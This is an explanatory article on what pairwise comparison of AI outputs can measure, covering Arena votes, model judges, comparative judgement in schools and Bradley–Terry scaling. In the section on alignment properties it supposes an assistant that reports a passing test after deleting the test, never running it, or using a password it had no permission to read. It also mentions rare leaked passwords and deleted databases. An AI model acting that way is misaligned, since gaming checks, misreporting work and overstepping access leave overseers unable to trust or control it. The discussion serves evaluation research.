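# What pairwise comparison of model outputs can and cannot measure about alignment

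## What a pairwise comparison records and where alignment work uses it

In a pairwise comparison, a judge looks at two things and says which is better, or which has more of some stated quality. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Researchers who evaluate AI assistants use this method mostly for outputs with no single correct form, such as essays, advice or code reviews. They use many such judgments to calculate how often each system wins, or to fit a rating to each system. Readers often take the result as a sign of how well aligned the system is, meaning roughly how far it behaves as people want it to.

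*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an early example of a pairwise comparison. The prompt was a multiple-choice question about what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, with a follow-up asking for three examples of how this affects daily life. LLaMA-13B, a model with no training as an assistant, answered with three nearly identical lines about increasing the money supply. Vicuna-13B, which the researchers had made by training LLaMA further on conversations, wrote a short paragraph each on interest rates, inflation and employment. OpenAI's GPT-4, acting as judge, chose Vicuna's answer and described it as "relevant and accurate".

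Vicuna's answer was inaccurate, and GPT-4 missed the error. The first example in the answer has bond buying raise interest rates on mortgages and car loans. It normally lowers them, because extra demand raises the price of bonds, and a higher price means a lower yield for the buyer. GPT-4's choice is still easy to defend, since an economist would probably also prefer three paragraphs with one error to three lines that explain nothing. But a table of results would record only that Vicuna beat LLaMA. It would leave out the error, the judge's reasons, the size of the gap between the two answers, and whether the winning answer was good enough to use.

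Stored comparison data often leave out the text that was compared. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, used a public log of about 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Each record gives the two models, the vote, a scrambled voter identifier, the time, the language, the text lengths and some tags for the kind of task. The log contains no prompts or answers, so nobody can search it for votes for answers that made a false claim about interest rates. The site's founders also left the conversations out of their first release. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023) explained in *Chatbot Arena* that publishing them would raise concerns about privacy and toxic content. The founders later published some conversations together with their votes.

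### Judges, win rates and direct scores

From here on, a judge is the person or model that chooses between two outputs. The question the judge is asked is part of the measurement. Arena's *How It Works* tells visitors to decide which answer "best fits your needs". Arena-Hard, a test that uses a model as judge, has a far longer instruction, which *EnGRICH* (2026) reprints. The judge must first write its own answer to the prompt, compare both assistants' answers with it, correct any mistakes, and then weigh helpfulness, relevance, concision and, where the task needs it, creativity. A system could win under one instruction and lose under the other without either judge making a mistake.

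The win rate is the share of comparisons a system wins against stated opponents, with ties counted by a stated rule (often as half a win). It depends a good deal on the opponents. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), judges preferred OpenAI's InstructGPT to the older GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but in 71% when GPT-3 had a few worked examples added to its prompt. A Bradley–Terry score, or the closely related Elo rating from chess, combines results against many opponents into one number per system.

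Direct scoring gives one output a grade, a label or a pass/fail verdict without comparing it to another output. Arena's pairwise vote includes a limited form of direct scoring, because a visitor who dislikes both answers can press "both are bad". Chen and colleagues tracked votes on pairs of models whose versions never changed. The share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, while in 2024 the stronger model's share of the decisive votes stayed flat. People kept choosing the same winners but became less satisfied with them, and a win rate alone would not have shown the drop in satisfaction.

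### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how far a result would repeat with new judgments, judges or prompts. Validity is how far the result reflects the property it is said to measure. A result can be highly reliable and still not valid. Pollitt and Elliott (2003), in *Finding a proper role for human judgement in the examination system*, considered whether paired comparison would expose a bias against untidy handwriting. If some examiners mind untidy handwriting more than others do, their choices conflict and the analysis detects the bias. If all examiners mind it equally, the analysis finds nothing, and neat handwriting becomes part of what the exam measures. Pollitt and Elliott thought this arguably fair to the candidates, since the same criteria apply to everyone, but it would make the exam a less valid measure of how well candidates understood the subject.

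Model judges raise the same problem, and *FUSE* (2026), a framework for evaluating dangerous capabilities, warns that agreement among them does not in itself mean they agree with human experts or with any independent truth. Model judges also sometimes disagree with each other. In *Can MLLMs Critique Like Humans?* (2026), they saw a photograph with two critiques of it, one by a person and one by a model, and chose the critique more useful to the photographer. Over the same 600 pairs, Claude Opus 5 preferred the model's critique 51.3% of the time and GPT-4o 88.7%. The judges largely agreed on how similar the two critiques were in substance, so they seem to have read the texts alike but valued them differently. Collecting more verdicts from GPT-4o would make its 88.7% more precise but would not show that its way of valuing critiques is right.

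Validity is harder to establish because the property usually can't be measured directly. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) calls such a property a "construct", a term from social science, and contrasts it with height, which can be measured directly. One test is whether separate measures of the same construct rise and fall together and can be distinguished from measures of something else. Evaluators often skip this work. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found widespread gaps in it across 445 language-model benchmarks.

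Another test compares the judge with reference labels, which are assessments of output quality made independently of that judge. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) treats human votes from Arena as the truth and shows that ranking systems by a model judge's raw verdicts can put them in the wrong order. Those votes are a sensible standard for what people prefer, but they would be a poor one for whether the answers were true, as the Federal Reserve example suggests.

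### Three uses in alignment work

The best-known use of pairwise comparison is ranking assistants. On Arena, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, votes, and then sees the models' names (Arena, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*). By mid-2026 Arena had counted more than 82 million votes. When human votes are too slow or expensive, researchers have a model choose between two systems' answers to each prompt in a set. Support for this substitution dates to 2023, when Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.

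Developers also use comparisons to train assistants. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to rank several outputs for the same prompt. They then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict which output the contractors would prefer, and trained the assistant to produce outputs that the reward model scored highly. A flaw in the judging does more damage here than on a leaderboard, because training pushes the assistant towards whatever the contractors overlooked or overvalued. Ouyang and colleagues say that the procedure fits a model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, not to any broader notion of human values.

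The third use concerns critics, which are models that criticize an output to help someone else judge it. OpenAI's CriticGPT, for example, pointed out that a file-access check in some code would let through any directory with a similar enough name. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) evaluated CriticGPT by showing contractors four critiques of the same code at once, without saying who or what had written them, and asking for ratings from 1 to 7 on several attributes. The researchers then turned the ratings into preferences, so that a critique rated 2 beat one rated 1, because people rate more consistently within one comparison than across many. They also warned that style affects preference rates and can make a model look better than it is. This is partly why they had contractors plant known bugs in the code, since they could then check whether a critique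 mentioned the bug, regardless of how well it read.

### Which alignment properties a judge can see

"Alignment" is too broad a word to measure as it stands. Ouyang and colleagues used it for acting on the user's intentions, both the explicit ones, such as instructions, and the implicit ones, such as staying truthful and not causing harm. Assistants that run commands, edit files and send messages on someone's behalf raise further concerns about what they do between the request and the reply. The word covers five properties here, and an evaluator can measure each of them separately:

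- Following the user's intent: doing what the user asked for, including what the user left unsaid because it seemed obvious.
- Truthfulness: making claims about the world that are correct.
- Avoiding harm to the user or to anyone else.
- Staying within permission: using only the access, tools and authority that someone has granted.
- Reporting its own work honestly, which includes admitting to steps that failed or that it never took.

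Intent is the easiest of these to judge from a single answer, at least when the judge wrote the prompt. A contractor hired to judge someone else's prompt has to guess what that person wanted. Judges can see some harms in the answer itself, such as an insult or a recipe for poison, but they can't see the later effects of bad advice. A judge who can only pick the better answer also can't record that the more helpful answer was the more dangerous one.

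False claims are also visible in the answers, but the judge must know the subject or take the time to check. In July 2026 Arena reported that it had used AI search agents to check more than two million claims from answers on its site. Across models, preference and factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation. The audit covers only claims that a web search can settle, so it doesn't fully measure truthfulness. The correlation also doesn't show whether voters miss the errors or notice them and care more about something else, but in either case their votes are a poor substitute for fact-checking.

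The last two properties appear only in conduct over time. Suppose a user asks an assistant to repair a program that fails a test, and the assistant replies that the test now passes. The reply reads the same whether the assistant fixed the program, deleted the test, never ran it, or succeeded by using a password from a file it had no permission to open. A judge who compares two such replies will probably prefer the clearer and more confident one. To tell these cases apart, the judge needs a record of what the assistant did. The record must cover many tasks, because an assistant that oversteps once in a hundred tasks will look blameless in most samples of ten.

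### From lifted weights to chatbot votes

The method comes from psychophysics, the study of how physical stimuli relate to what people perceive. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that a person who compares the same two weights repeatedly does not always give the same answer. He used this inconsistency to estimate how far apart two items lie on the observer's scale, with a larger distance when one beats the other more regularly. He argued that this also worked for qualities no instrument can measure, such as the excellence of handwriting specimens or children's drawings, provided the researcher first specified what the judges were to compare. From 1996 British exam boards used paired comparison to check whether their papers set the same standard, and in 2004 Alastair Pollitt proposed it as a replacement for marking. In *Using Adaptive Comparative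 Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (2012), Whitehouse and Pollitt had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean no measurement error. Their software picked well-matched pairs, which may inflate that figure. The company No More Marking has since assessed over three million pieces of school writing in this way and has offered AI judges alongside human ones since 2025.

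Zheng and colleagues published the first Arena leaderboard on 3 May 2023, some years after researchers had begun training models on human comparisons. It gave Elo ratings for nine chatbots, based on 4,700 public votes. Zheng and colleagues used comparison because it is very hard to write a program that grades open-ended answers. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) add in *Chatbot Arena* that a large crowd of strangers will not apply one grading rubric consistently, but each of them can say which of two answers is better. Whitehouse and Pollitt's judges, who were geography teachers, had a written statement of what matters in the subject to guide their choices, whereas each Arena visitor applies their own standard.

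### The evaluator's questions

Someone who runs a pairwise evaluation, or has to decide whether to believe one, meets these questions in roughly this order:

1. Which property is the evaluation meant to measure, and can the judge see it in the material provided?
2. Would a direct score serve better than a comparison?
3. How do the choices become a number, and what happens to ties?
4. Does the verdict change when the two outputs swap places, or when one of them is longer or more neatly formatted?
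5. Would the result repeat with other judges and other prompts?
6. Does a single ranking fit the choices at all, or do they run in circles or split the judges into camps?
7. What bias might all the judges share, so that repeating the judgments would never reveal it?
8. Is the winner good enough by some absolute standard?
9. What decision can the win rate then support?

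## Choosing between comparisons and direct scores

Suppose two teachers grade essays from 1 to 7, and one is stricter than the other. The strict teacher gives a good essay a 4, and the lenient teacher gives a weaker essay a 5. Ranking the essays by grade puts them in the wrong order. If either teacher had read both essays and picked the better one, strictness would not have mattered, because it would have applied equally to both.

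A judge's score for an output is roughly q + b + e, where q is the output's quality, b is the judge's leniency or severity, and e is random error. When one judge considers two outputs in one sitting, b is the same for both and drops out of the difference, even if the judge is stricter on some days than on others. According to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), people's rating scales can differ substantially even after careful training, and one person's scale can shift from day to day.

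Only a bias that applies equally to both outputs cancels in this way. A judge who likes long answers will still favour the longer one. The cancellation depends on having one judge handle both outputs, so direct scores can also provide it if each judge scores both and the evaluator subtracts one score from the other. McAleese and colleagues did something close to this when they turned side-by-side ratings of critiques into preferences.

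### The argument over school exams

The fullest case for comparison comes from education. In *Comparative judgement for assessment*, Pollitt (2012) notes that marking is little more than two centuries old and that universities adopted it mainly to cope with growing numbers of graduates. He assumes that earlier examiners judged each piece of work as a whole, and he thinks people who rely on exam results still expect that kind of judgment. He believes comparison restores it with very high reliability.

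Advocates also appeal to the psychologist Donald Laming, whom Whitehouse and Pollitt quote: "All judgements are comparisons of one thing with another." If Laming is right, a teacher who gives an essay 14 out of 20 is already comparing it with something, perhaps the mark scheme or the previous essay, but nobody else knows what. In a pairwise comparison, both items are known. Jones (2024), in *Validity objections to comparative judgement*, points out that people are bad at stating a room's temperature in degrees but good at telling whether it is colder outside. He also cites a study of secondary school students who assessed each other's work. Their direct scores did not agree (an average correlation of −0.02), while their comparisons had a reliability of 0.86.

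Part of such an advantage may come from the number of judgements, since judges usually look at each script many times in comparison but only once or twice in ordinary marking. Benton and Gallacher's *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* lists other possible sources, including the statistical model that converts the choices into scores.

Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, think advocates of the method draw more support from Laming than his work gives. Laming called these judgments "little better than ordinal", meaning that they give little more than an order. He thought people compare better than they estimate, but he did not claim that they do either well. He also thought people could not resist outside suggestion when a comparison has no objective basis, and he concluded that exams should use only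 questions that can be marked objectively. Kelly and colleagues also doubt that findings about handwriting samples and short statements apply to essays. A judge has to remember the first essay while reading the second, and may fall back on a private standard, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

Kelly and colleagues also object that without a scoring rubric, a list of what earns marks, it is hard to know what the experts rewarded. Advocates of comparison say a rubric imposes its writer's view of quality and that experts do better without one. Kelly and colleagues cite a study in which students and teachers separately compared the same pupils' work on a chemistry experiment. The students prioritized factual recall and the teachers scientific explanation. Both groups produced highly reliable scales (0.893 and 0.874), so reliability could not show which group had measured understanding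 of chemistry.

In *The validity of comparative judgement*, Jones and Inglis (2023) reply that they never took validity for granted, and list the tests they have run. In secondary school mathematics, students' numeracy scores predicted how well they did under comparison, but their writing scores did not. In primary school, both numeracy and writing scores predicted the results, so the judges were partly rewarding good writing. After another mathematics exam, expert judges said that untidy presentation had counted against a script, a bias Pollitt and Elliott had worried about. *Five go marking an exam question* reports that twelve judges who compared 64 scripts were consistent, but their results matched the conventional marks disappointingly poorly. The worst discrepancies seemed to come from inadequate judging criteria.

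These replies show that comparison can work well when someone checks what the judges responded to, but not that expert comparisons are valid simply because experts made them. Jones and Inglis agree that the judges' expertise alone would be a weak basis for reform. Evaluators of AI systems would benefit from writing down criteria, even though comparison works without them, and then checking which features of an answer predict that it wins.

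### Rankings from model judges

Using a single model to score every output removes differences in severity between judges, but model judges' scores bunch together. In *From Scores to Signs*, Sood (2026) examined 480 answers scored by GPT-4.1-nano and, as a reference, by GPT-5, a stronger model. GPT-4.1-nano gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of them. Its scores correlated only moderately with GPT-5's (0.39), but when it scored two answers differently, its ranking matched GPT-5's 73.6% of the time. Sood concludes that such a judge is better at ordering than at measuring. But the analysis used differences between direct scores, so it doesn't show that asking for a comparison would have worked better.

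*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* provides that evidence for one task, picking the best of several answers to the same prompt. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, coarse direct scoring gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs. In a test with two answers per prompt, choosing by direct score achieved 21.1% of the improvement that perfect choices would have made over random ones. Asking the judge to compare the answers raised this to 61.2%.

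When a model's scores bunch together, spreading them out doesn't reliably make them more accurate. In *Aligning with Human Judgement*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) adjusted a model's scores to allow for how often people gave each grade. The average error fell from 1.62 to 1.16 points on one dataset but rose from 0.78 to 0.86 on another. If the model had only been too strict or too generous, the adjustment should have reduced the error on both. Liu and colleagues infer that models and people have different standards for what deserves a 4. They also found that rankings built from comparisons matched human judgments better.

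In *Correct Looks Better*, an ICML paper, Remeli and Hardt (2026) tested both formats on questions with known answers. They took five benchmarks covering school mathematics, graduate-level science, factual recall and general reasoning, and removed the options from multiple-choice questions so that models had to write out their answers. For comparisons, the judge saw two answers to a question, but not the answer key, and chose the one it was more confident was right. They ranked the models by fitting Bradley–Terry scores to these choices, then checked the ranking against the models' true accuracy. For direct scoring, the same judge labelled each answer correct, incorrect or not attempted.

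With gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, as the judge, comparisons put only 6% to 9% of model pairs in the wrong order on four of the benchmarks. Direct labels did slightly better on all four and needed fewer calls to the judge. The results were different on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions of which gpt-oss-20b could answer only 4.9%. There, comparisons put 20% of pairs in the wrong order and direct labels 38%. The table gives the rank correlation with true accuracy for all five judges, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation.

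| Judge | Five benchmarks, comparisons | Five benchmarks, direct labels | SimpleQA, comparisons | SimpleQA, direct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| gemma-3-27b-it | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| phi-4 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.16 | −0.48 |

The set-up partly explains phi-4's result on SimpleQA. When labelling answers directly, phi-4 marked 77% of non-answers as incorrect, which penalized models that admitted they didn't know, whereas Remeli and Hardt had dropped pairs with non-answers from the comparisons. But phi-4's direct labels were also useless on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, where they correlated with accuracy at −0.09, while its comparisons correlated at 0.91.

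On SimpleQA, Gemma labeled 91% of attempted answers correct, although even the best models were right only about half the time. Its direct labels still ranked the models well because the few "incorrect" labels fell mostly on the weakest ones. An evaluator who used the labels to estimate accuracy would have greatly overestimated it.

On this evidence, direct scoring ranks systems about as well as comparison when the judge can do the task, and comparison is usually safer when the judge is weak or untested. Remeli and Hardt leave open whether this holds for open-ended requests, for which most people use pairwise judging.

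### When two answers are close

In about 58% of Remeli and Hardt's pairs, both answers were right or both were wrong, so the judge had to choose based on something other than correctness. One such factor was repetition, since some models keep repeating themselves after the final answer. When Remeli and Hardt added repetition to one answer, o3 chose it in 29% of comparisons, down from 65%. The repetition had no clear effect when exactly one of the two answers was correct.

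Repetition did little harm to the rankings because it tended to accompany wrong answers. Even a ranking built only from the uninformative pairs correlated at 0.68 with true accuracy. This result depends on developers not exploiting repetition as a cue. A developer could train a model to stop cleanly and win more comparisons without making it more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models optimized to win.

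Suppose two answers both deserve a 5 out of 7, and a confident tone raises the judge's opinion of an answer by 0.2. A judge who gives whole grades will usually give both a 5. If asked to choose between them, the same judge will tend to pick the confident answer, since nothing else separates them. If the confident answer deserved only a 3, the extra 0.2 wouldn't be enough for it to win. Whole grades hide real differences of 0.2 for the same reason they hide the effect of tone, which is why they did so badly at picking the better of two answers.

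The effect can occur even with an unbiased judge. In *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, an ACL student workshop paper, Levtsov and Ustalov (2025) compared nine programs that detect toxic comments. Each program gave a comment a score from 0 to 1, and in each pairing the program whose score was closer to the correct label won. The least accurate program, XGBoost, ranked first under Bradley–Terry. It gave only 0s and 1s, so whenever it was right, it beat programs that were also right but gave slightly less extreme scores. After Levtsov and Ustalov rounded every score to 0 or 1, 88% of comparisons became ties and the ranking closely followed accuracy.

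In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took answers that followed a set of formatting instructions equally well and added distracting features to some, making them more assertive, wordier or more flattering. When model judges scored the answers directly, the two versions tied in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge. When asked to compare the versions, the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of cases, although the prompt allowed ties.

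They then took pairs of answers from MT-Bench, a set of conversational prompts, and noted which answer each judge preferred. A model rewrote the losing answer in one of the three styles, with instructions not to change its facts or correct its mistakes. The judges now preferred the rewritten answer in about 35% of comparisons, while direct scores reversed in about 9% of cases. The four judges were open models from the Llama and Qwen families, and their averages ranged from 32% to 38% for comparisons and from 9% to 10% for direct scores.

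A low flip rate is not enough to recommend a format, since a judge who gave every answer a 5 would never flip. Tripathi and colleagues offer more persuasive evidence in another experiment. They wrote answers that broke one, two or three formatting instructions, which a program could verify, and paired each with an answer that broke none. Judges usually identified the better answer in both formats. When the faulty answer sounded assertive, their accuracy fell sharply under comparison, especially if the answer broke only one or two instructions, but held steady under direct scoring.

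Jeong, Park and colleagues (2024), in *The Comparative Trap*, found that whether comparisons or direct scores work better depends on the material being judged. On ordinary answers from MT-Bench, GPT-4o agreed with human preferences 69% of the time when it compared answers and 52% when it scored them separately. Ties may explain part of that gap, because the direct judges gave whole-number scores. Direct scoring did better on 319 pairs from LLMBar, a test in which one answer looks good but doesn't follow the instruction. GPT-3.5 chose correctly 52% of the time with direct scores and 36% with comparisons, which is below chance. Direct scoring led by 10 points with GPT-4o-mini and 2 points with GPT-4o (88% to 86%), so a stronger judge may mostly avoid the problem.

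The judges often chose the worse answer even after correctly describing its flaw. Jeong and colleagues found this in 64 of the 100 explanations they read for wrong verdicts. Their remedy is to have the judge assess each answer separately in writing, then use both assessments to compare them. This raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on the deceptive pairs from 36% to 54%, made almost no difference to GPT-4o, and reduced accuracy on ordinary answers little or not at all. It requires an extra call to the judge for each answer, though an evaluator can reuse the assessment whenever that answer appears again.

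Comparisons are useful for learning a judge's tastes because they can detect preferences that direct scores miss. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of models that judge speech, direct scores showed no consistent preference for recordings with richer content, but in comparisons the judges chose the richer recording 57% to 85% of the time.

These flip rates are compatible with Remeli and Hardt's good rankings. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, show that a judge is inconsistent mostly on close pairs, where a wrong choice does little damage to the ranking, while pairs far apart largely settle the order. Remeli and Hardt ranked models of quite different abilities and left out any within one percentage point of another. On one benchmark, putting those models back lowered the correlation only from 0.85 to 0.82. Tripathi and colleagues deliberately matched the answers.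 A developer who compares this month's assistant with last month's is closer to the situation Tripathi and colleagues studied, and should worry more about tone. Corrections for length and formatting remove some of the effect.

### Rare failures

A comparison doesn't record the size of a win, so it also hides the size of a failure. Levtsov and Ustalov showed this with systems that rewrite a text to reverse its emotional tone. They added long random strings to 5% of each system's outputs and ranked the damaged versions alongside the originals. One metric was edit distance, the average number of character changes needed to reach the reference text, where lower is better. On this metric, the damaged version of the best system fell below the undamaged runner-up (273 against 230). Its Bradley–Terry score dropped only from 0.240 to 0.189, still well above the runner-up's 0.093, because the random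 strings made it lose some comparisons on the damaged 5% of outputs while it kept winning the others.

Levtsov and Ustalov see this tolerance of rare failures as partly an advantage of comparison, because it can pick out a promising system that an average score would rank low. But that tolerance is dangerous when the failure is a deleted database or advice to stop taking a medicine. Win rates also don't show anything that affects both systems equally, such as the falling satisfaction of Arena's voters. Two equally good assistants would each win about half their comparisons with each other whether both leaked a password in 3% of tasks or in 30%. Sood, who argues for win rates in general, accepts that they can't support a safety threshold on their own.

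To measure how often a model fails, an evaluator needs to label each output or task separately and count the failures. An average score can hide rare failures, because one disastrous answer among twenty excellent ones barely changes it. For a failure that occurs once in a hundred tasks, a sample of about 300 tasks gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

The table below matches the evaluator's question to a format.

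| The evaluator's question | Format | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Which is better, on a quality that is hard to define, such as the usefulness of advice? | Pairwise comparison, with written criteria and a tie option | Whether tone, length or layout decides the close pairs |
| Which is more often correct? | Direct labels if the judge can do the task, comparisons if the judge is weak or untested | The judge's own accuracy on questions with known answers |
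| Is it good enough? | A direct score against a written standard, or comparison with an anchor | Whether the judge's passes and fails match reference labels |
| How often does it fail, and how badly? | A pass/fail label for each task, with a note of how serious each failure was | Whether the sample is large enough to contain rare failures |

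## Turning choices into a scale: Thurstone and Bradley–Terry

Pairwise comparison produces a list of verdicts, which the evaluator has to turn into numbers. The simplest number is the win rate, but it depends on the opponents. Suppose judges prefer system A's answers to system B's 75% of the time, and B's to system C's 75% of the time. A's win rate would be 75% if it faced only B and, by the calculation below, about 90% if it faced only C. A developer can therefore raise a system's win rate by picking weaker opponents.

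An even schedule removes most of this problem. In *Ranking Unraveled*, Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues (2025) ranked models by win rate and by Bradley–Terry score on two sets of human votes. In the first, 11 models had between 501 and 529 comparisons each, and the two rankings correlated at 0.98. In the second, from Chatbot Arena, some models had fewer than 1,000 comparisons and others more than 30,000, and the correlation was 0.91.

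A scale deals with uneven schedules by giving each system a number, chosen so that the gap between two systems' numbers predicts how often one beats the other. Thurstone's 1927 model and the model Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 both do this. Ernst Zermelo had already worked out the Bradley–Terry model for tournaments in 1929. Bradley wrote in *Paired Comparisons* that the main users of such methods were food technologists, market researchers and people who rank sports teams.

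### Thurstone's model

Thurstone supposed that an item makes an impression on the judge somewhere on a scale from worse to better, and that the impression varies from one occasion to the next. Item A's impressions have average S_A and standard deviation σ_A. On each occasion the judge picks the item that makes the higher impression, so the item with the lower average sometimes wins.

If the impressions follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, so does the difference between two of them. Its average is S_A − S_B. Its spread depends on both items' spreads and on r, the correlation between the two impressions. A wins whenever the difference is above zero, which gives

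P(A beats B) = Φ( (S_A − S_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2rσ_Aσ_B) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below the point z standard deviations above its average. The evaluator works backwards from the observed win rate. A win rate of 75% corresponds to z = 0.674.

In this form the equation has too many unknowns, because r could differ for every pair. Thurstone described five cases that simplify it in different ways. The simplest, Case V, assumes that every item has the same spread σ and that r is zero. The denominator is then σ√2, and if σ is the unit of the scale, the gap between two items is 1.414 × z. Thurstone recommended this version only for "rather coarse scaling".

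In the example, A is 0.954 units above B, and B is 0.954 units above C, so A is 1.908 units above C. Dividing this difference by 1.414 gives z = 1.349, so Thurstone's model predicts that A beats C 91% of the time.

The correlation r can be positive, because a judge in a generous mood may think better of both items, or negative, because a very good item may make the other look worse. If r is the same for every pair, setting it to zero only changes the scale's unit, but if r varies, Case V makes some gaps too large relative to others.

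For a single judge, Thurstone treated the bell curve as part of the scale's definition, spacing the scale so that the judge's impressions would be normally distributed. For a group of judges, the bell curve is an assumption, which he thought safe unless the group is "split in some curious way with prejudices" for or against particular features. If half the voters love emoji and half hate them, the group is split in this way, and the average impression describes neither half.

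### Bradley–Terry and Elo points

The Bradley–Terry model gives each system a positive strength π. A's chance of beating B is its share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = π_A / (π_A + π_B)

With strengths of 3 and 1, A wins three times for every loss, so its odds are 3 to 1. It is easier to work with the logarithm of the strength, u = ln π, because ratios then become gaps:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u_A − u_B))

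This S-shaped curve is the logistic function. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula also follows from assumptions like Thurstone's. The impressions still vary around an average, but they follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail. The difference between two such impressions follows the logistic curve.

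In the example, each step has odds of 3 to 1, so each gap is ln 3, or about 1.10. Adding gaps multiplies the odds, so A's odds against C are 9 to 1, a win rate of 90%.

Leaderboards usually convert these scores to the point system that Arpad Elo devised for chess, in which a 400-point gap means odds of 10 to 1. The gap in points is 400 × log₁₀(odds), or about 174 times the gap in u. Odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a gap of 191 points, and odds of 9 to 1 to a gap of 382. The table extends the example to a longer chain of systems, each of which beats the next 75% of the time.

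| Steps apart | Gap in Elo points | Bradley–Terry prediction | Thurstone prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 191 | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 382 | 90.0% | 91.1% |
| 3 | 573 | 96.4% | 97.8% |
| 4 | 763 | 98.8% | 99.7% |

The two models' predictions differ much only when systems are far apart. At four steps, Bradley–Terry predicts that the weaker system wins about once in 82 comparisons, and Thurstone's model predicts about once in 290. An ordinary evaluation could not show which is right, because even if the 75% figures were exact, distinguishing 90.0% from 91.1% would take nearly 3,000 comparisons of A with C. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, say that researchers usually prefer the logistic curve because its heavier tails fit real data better and it is easier to compute.

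Converting ratings to win rates also helps in interpreting small rating gaps. In December 2023, Chiang, Li and colleagues reported Arena ratings of 1112 and 1106 for two versions of GPT-3.5 in *New models & Elo system update*. A six-point lead means an expected win rate of 50.9%.

### Fitting the scores

With three or more systems, the observed win rates rarely line up with any single set of scores. The evaluator looks for the scores that make the recorded verdicts as probable as possible, taken together. If w_ij is the number of times system i beat system j, the quantity to maximize is the log-likelihood:

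log-likelihood = the sum, over all i and j, of w_ij × ln P(i beats j)

Each verdict adds to the total the logarithm of its probability under the scores, so a very unlikely verdict lowers the total a great deal. A computer starts from arbitrary scores and adjusts them until the total stops rising. At that point, every system's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

A Bradley–Terry fit that matches each model's total wins can still be wrong about individual pairs. Suppose judges make 100 comparisons of each pair in the example. A beats B 75 times and B beats C 75 times, but A beats C only 80 times instead of the predicted 90. The best fit puts 149 points between A and B and another 149 between B and C. It predicts that A beats B 70% of the time and C 85% of the time. This gives A the right total, 155 wins, but is off by about five wins against each opponent. The mismatch isn't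 visible on a leaderboard that shows only the three scores, so an evaluator should also list the predicted and observed win rates for every pair.

A single measure of fit is a poor substitute for that list. Revelle, who wrote a program for Thurstone scaling, tried it on 100 random rankings and reports that the fit was "practically perfect, even though the data are meaningless". The fit was good because random rankings produce win rates near 50%, which is what a scale predicts when every item has about the same score.

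Chess ratings use the same curve but are updated after each game. A player's rating changes by K × (S − P), where S is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss, P is the predicted chance of winning, and K sets the size of the change. With K at 32, a player expected to win 75% of the time gains 8 points for a win and loses 24 for a defeat. The order of the games affects the result. If two equally rated players each win one game against the other, the winner of the second game finishes about three points ahead, whereas a Bradley–Terry fit gives them equal scores.

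Giving recent games more influence makes sense for chess players, who improve and decline, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't change, so the order of the votes should not matter. In December 2023 Chiang and colleagues announced that the Arena leaderboard was moving to Bradley–Terry from Elo updates, which it had used since its launch. According to *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking software, the leaderboards use a Bradley–Terry model with an adjustment for models with fewer comparisons.

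The evidence for the switch is mixed. Daynauth and colleagues examined sets of three Arena models in which the first usually beat the second and the second usually beat the third. Bradley–Terry kept that order in 77% of the sets and Elo in 68%. But Elo was better at predicting Arena votes left out of the fit, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, where 1 is perfect) of 0.90, against 0.82 for Bradley–Terry. On the smaller, evenly scheduled dataset, both scored 0.87. Elo's results also varied considerably with the choice of K, which is a problem for a published ranking because the votes don't determine K.

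### The zero and the unit

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores. Adding 1,000 points to every system's score leaves every predicted win rate unchanged, so evaluators have to choose where to put zero. Some set the average score to zero, and others give one system a fixed score.

The choice affects how scores on a leaderboard change from month to month. In the example, with the average set to zero, A has 191 points, B has 0 and C has −191. If a new system arrives that beats A 75% of the time, resetting the average to zero lowers the other scores by about 95 points. A drops from 191 to 95 although its answers are the same as before. According to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes*, Arena now ties the scores on its agent leaderboard to a set of established models, so that a score no longer falls just because the field has improved. This keeps the scores steady but doesn't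 show whether the established models are good enough to use.

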